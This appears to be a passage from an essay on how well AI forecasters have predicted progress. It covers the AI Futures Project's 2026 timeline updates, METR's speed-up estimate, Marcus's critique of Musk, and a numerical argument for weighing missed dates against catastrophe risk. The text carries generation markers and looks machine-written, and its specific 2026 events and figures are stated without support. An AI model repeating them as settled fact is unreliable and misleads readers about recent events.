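The group's timelines lengthened in 2025 but shortened again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

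Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

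That was a bad miss, in the opposite direction from the ones critics expect of this group. A reader who assumed these people always predict things too soon, and pushed their August dates back, would have made the forecast worse. But the November update depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The dates have moved by years in both directions since 2025, so neither Pinker nor the authors should rely much on any one of them.

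Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspected that talk of AI doom works like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. Valentine proposed that if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025, worried people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Few people on either side have said in advance what result would count against their view. The test is vague, as Valentine admitted, and after the mathematical proofs of 2026 it is already hard to imagine 2028 feeling like 2025. If 2028 does feel different, that would show that AI had kept improving, but not that it will kill us.

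### Marcus on Musk and the AI companies

On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus noted that this closely resembled Musk's 2024 forecast for the end of 2025, but was dated two years later. He complained that most reporters repeat such predictions without looking at Musk's poor record on dates. He also wanted them to ask about motive, since Musk's errors always lean in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Marcus said technology reporters seldom do this, though political reporters do it routinely.

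This is good advice, and reporters should follow it when they interview Marcus too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent success in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Many AI researchers were also skeptical. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes until about 2054.

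Todd's comparison also suggests that a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast useless. Over the past 18 months, company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Most people without shares to sell expected slower progress than actually occurred.

Marcus also complains that people at AI companies may know little about the world beyond their technical field. After Coxon warned about extinction, Marcus defended him against attempts to smear him, but said that doomers seem to know "not the slightest thing" about how war works, even though they imagine a war between humans and machines. He also doubted that they had thought through the effects of their campaigns.

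This objection, like Ballantyne's to trespassers, is about judging matters outside one's field, and it would apply even to an employee whose forecasts had all come true. It is a reason to weigh the parts of an employee's estimate separately. Employees can see models that the public can't, so their view of how soon AI will become very capable deserves extra weight, but that access doesn't justify giving extra weight to their view of whether armies and governments could stop it.

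A psychologist who has studied neural networks isn't an obvious authority on war either. If hardly anyone in the argument knows much about war, it makes sense to ask people who do, such as soldiers and military historians. Marcus's complaint is a reason to give less weight to confident warnings from AI staff, but it gives us no reason to prefer his confidence that humanity would survive.

### Too soon and too little

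People who fear AI have often expected things too soon, while skeptics have expected too little. Both errors should lower a reader's trust in their forecasts of progress, but they call for opposite corrections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried person sees a 60% chance that AI capable of overpowering humanity will exist by 2030, a 95% chance that it will exist by 2100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Ignoring any delay between its arrival and the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 12% by 2030 and 19% by 2100. A reader who thinks the dates are too early might cut the first two numbers to 20% and 90%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4% by 2030 and 18% by 2100. Missed dates are therefore a strong reason to doubt a warning about the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt one about the century. The extra time might also help people make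 AI safer, in which case the 20% should fall too.

For a skeptic who thought AI would never become so capable, the correction raises the estimate for the whole century. Garfinkel's main charge against Yudkowsky is overconfidence, which needs a different correction. That correction should lower a 99% estimate of doom, and it should raise a 0.01% estimate if the person who gave it is also habitually overconfident.

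The result also depends on the date of the check. By 2010, neither the nanotechnology nor the superhuman AI that Yudkowsky had expected had arrived, and a skeptic who had predicted slow progress would have looked wise. Since 2022, people who expected rapid progress have done much better. Anyone who always expects rapid progress will look good after a period like that, so a fair comparison has to include the slow years too.

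### Does anyone apply one rule?

Applying the test consistently means counting successes as well as failures and scoring each claim by how confident the person was. Anyone who excuses Yudkowsky's mistakes because he was young, was breaking new ground, or later disowned them must also excuse skeptics' mistakes when the same reasons apply. Consistency also means treating accuracy about AI's progress as only weak evidence about catastrophe, whoever was accurate.

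The main opponents don't come close to applying the test evenly to both sides. Alexander lists Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and calls him stubborn. By that standard, Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999, 2001 and 2008 should count against Yudkowsky, though Alexander could fairly reply that his own case doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's authority. Pinker points to a scenario's early date, so he can hardly object when critics cite his statements about GPT-4. Marcus wants reporters to examine Musk's record but describes his own predictions about neural networks as almost entirely correct. Garfinkel examined one person's failures and expressly made no claim about how good his own record was.

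The AI Futures Project does better, because it publishes its errors in both directions. Todd does too. He scored himself along with everyone else and reported that he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

The blogger Dan Luu has checked predictions from people on both sides. In 2022 Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Luu later reviewed Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, after disclosing Luu's own possible biases, such as a small financial interest in AI companies through index funds. Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue rose 22% the next year, to $201 billion.
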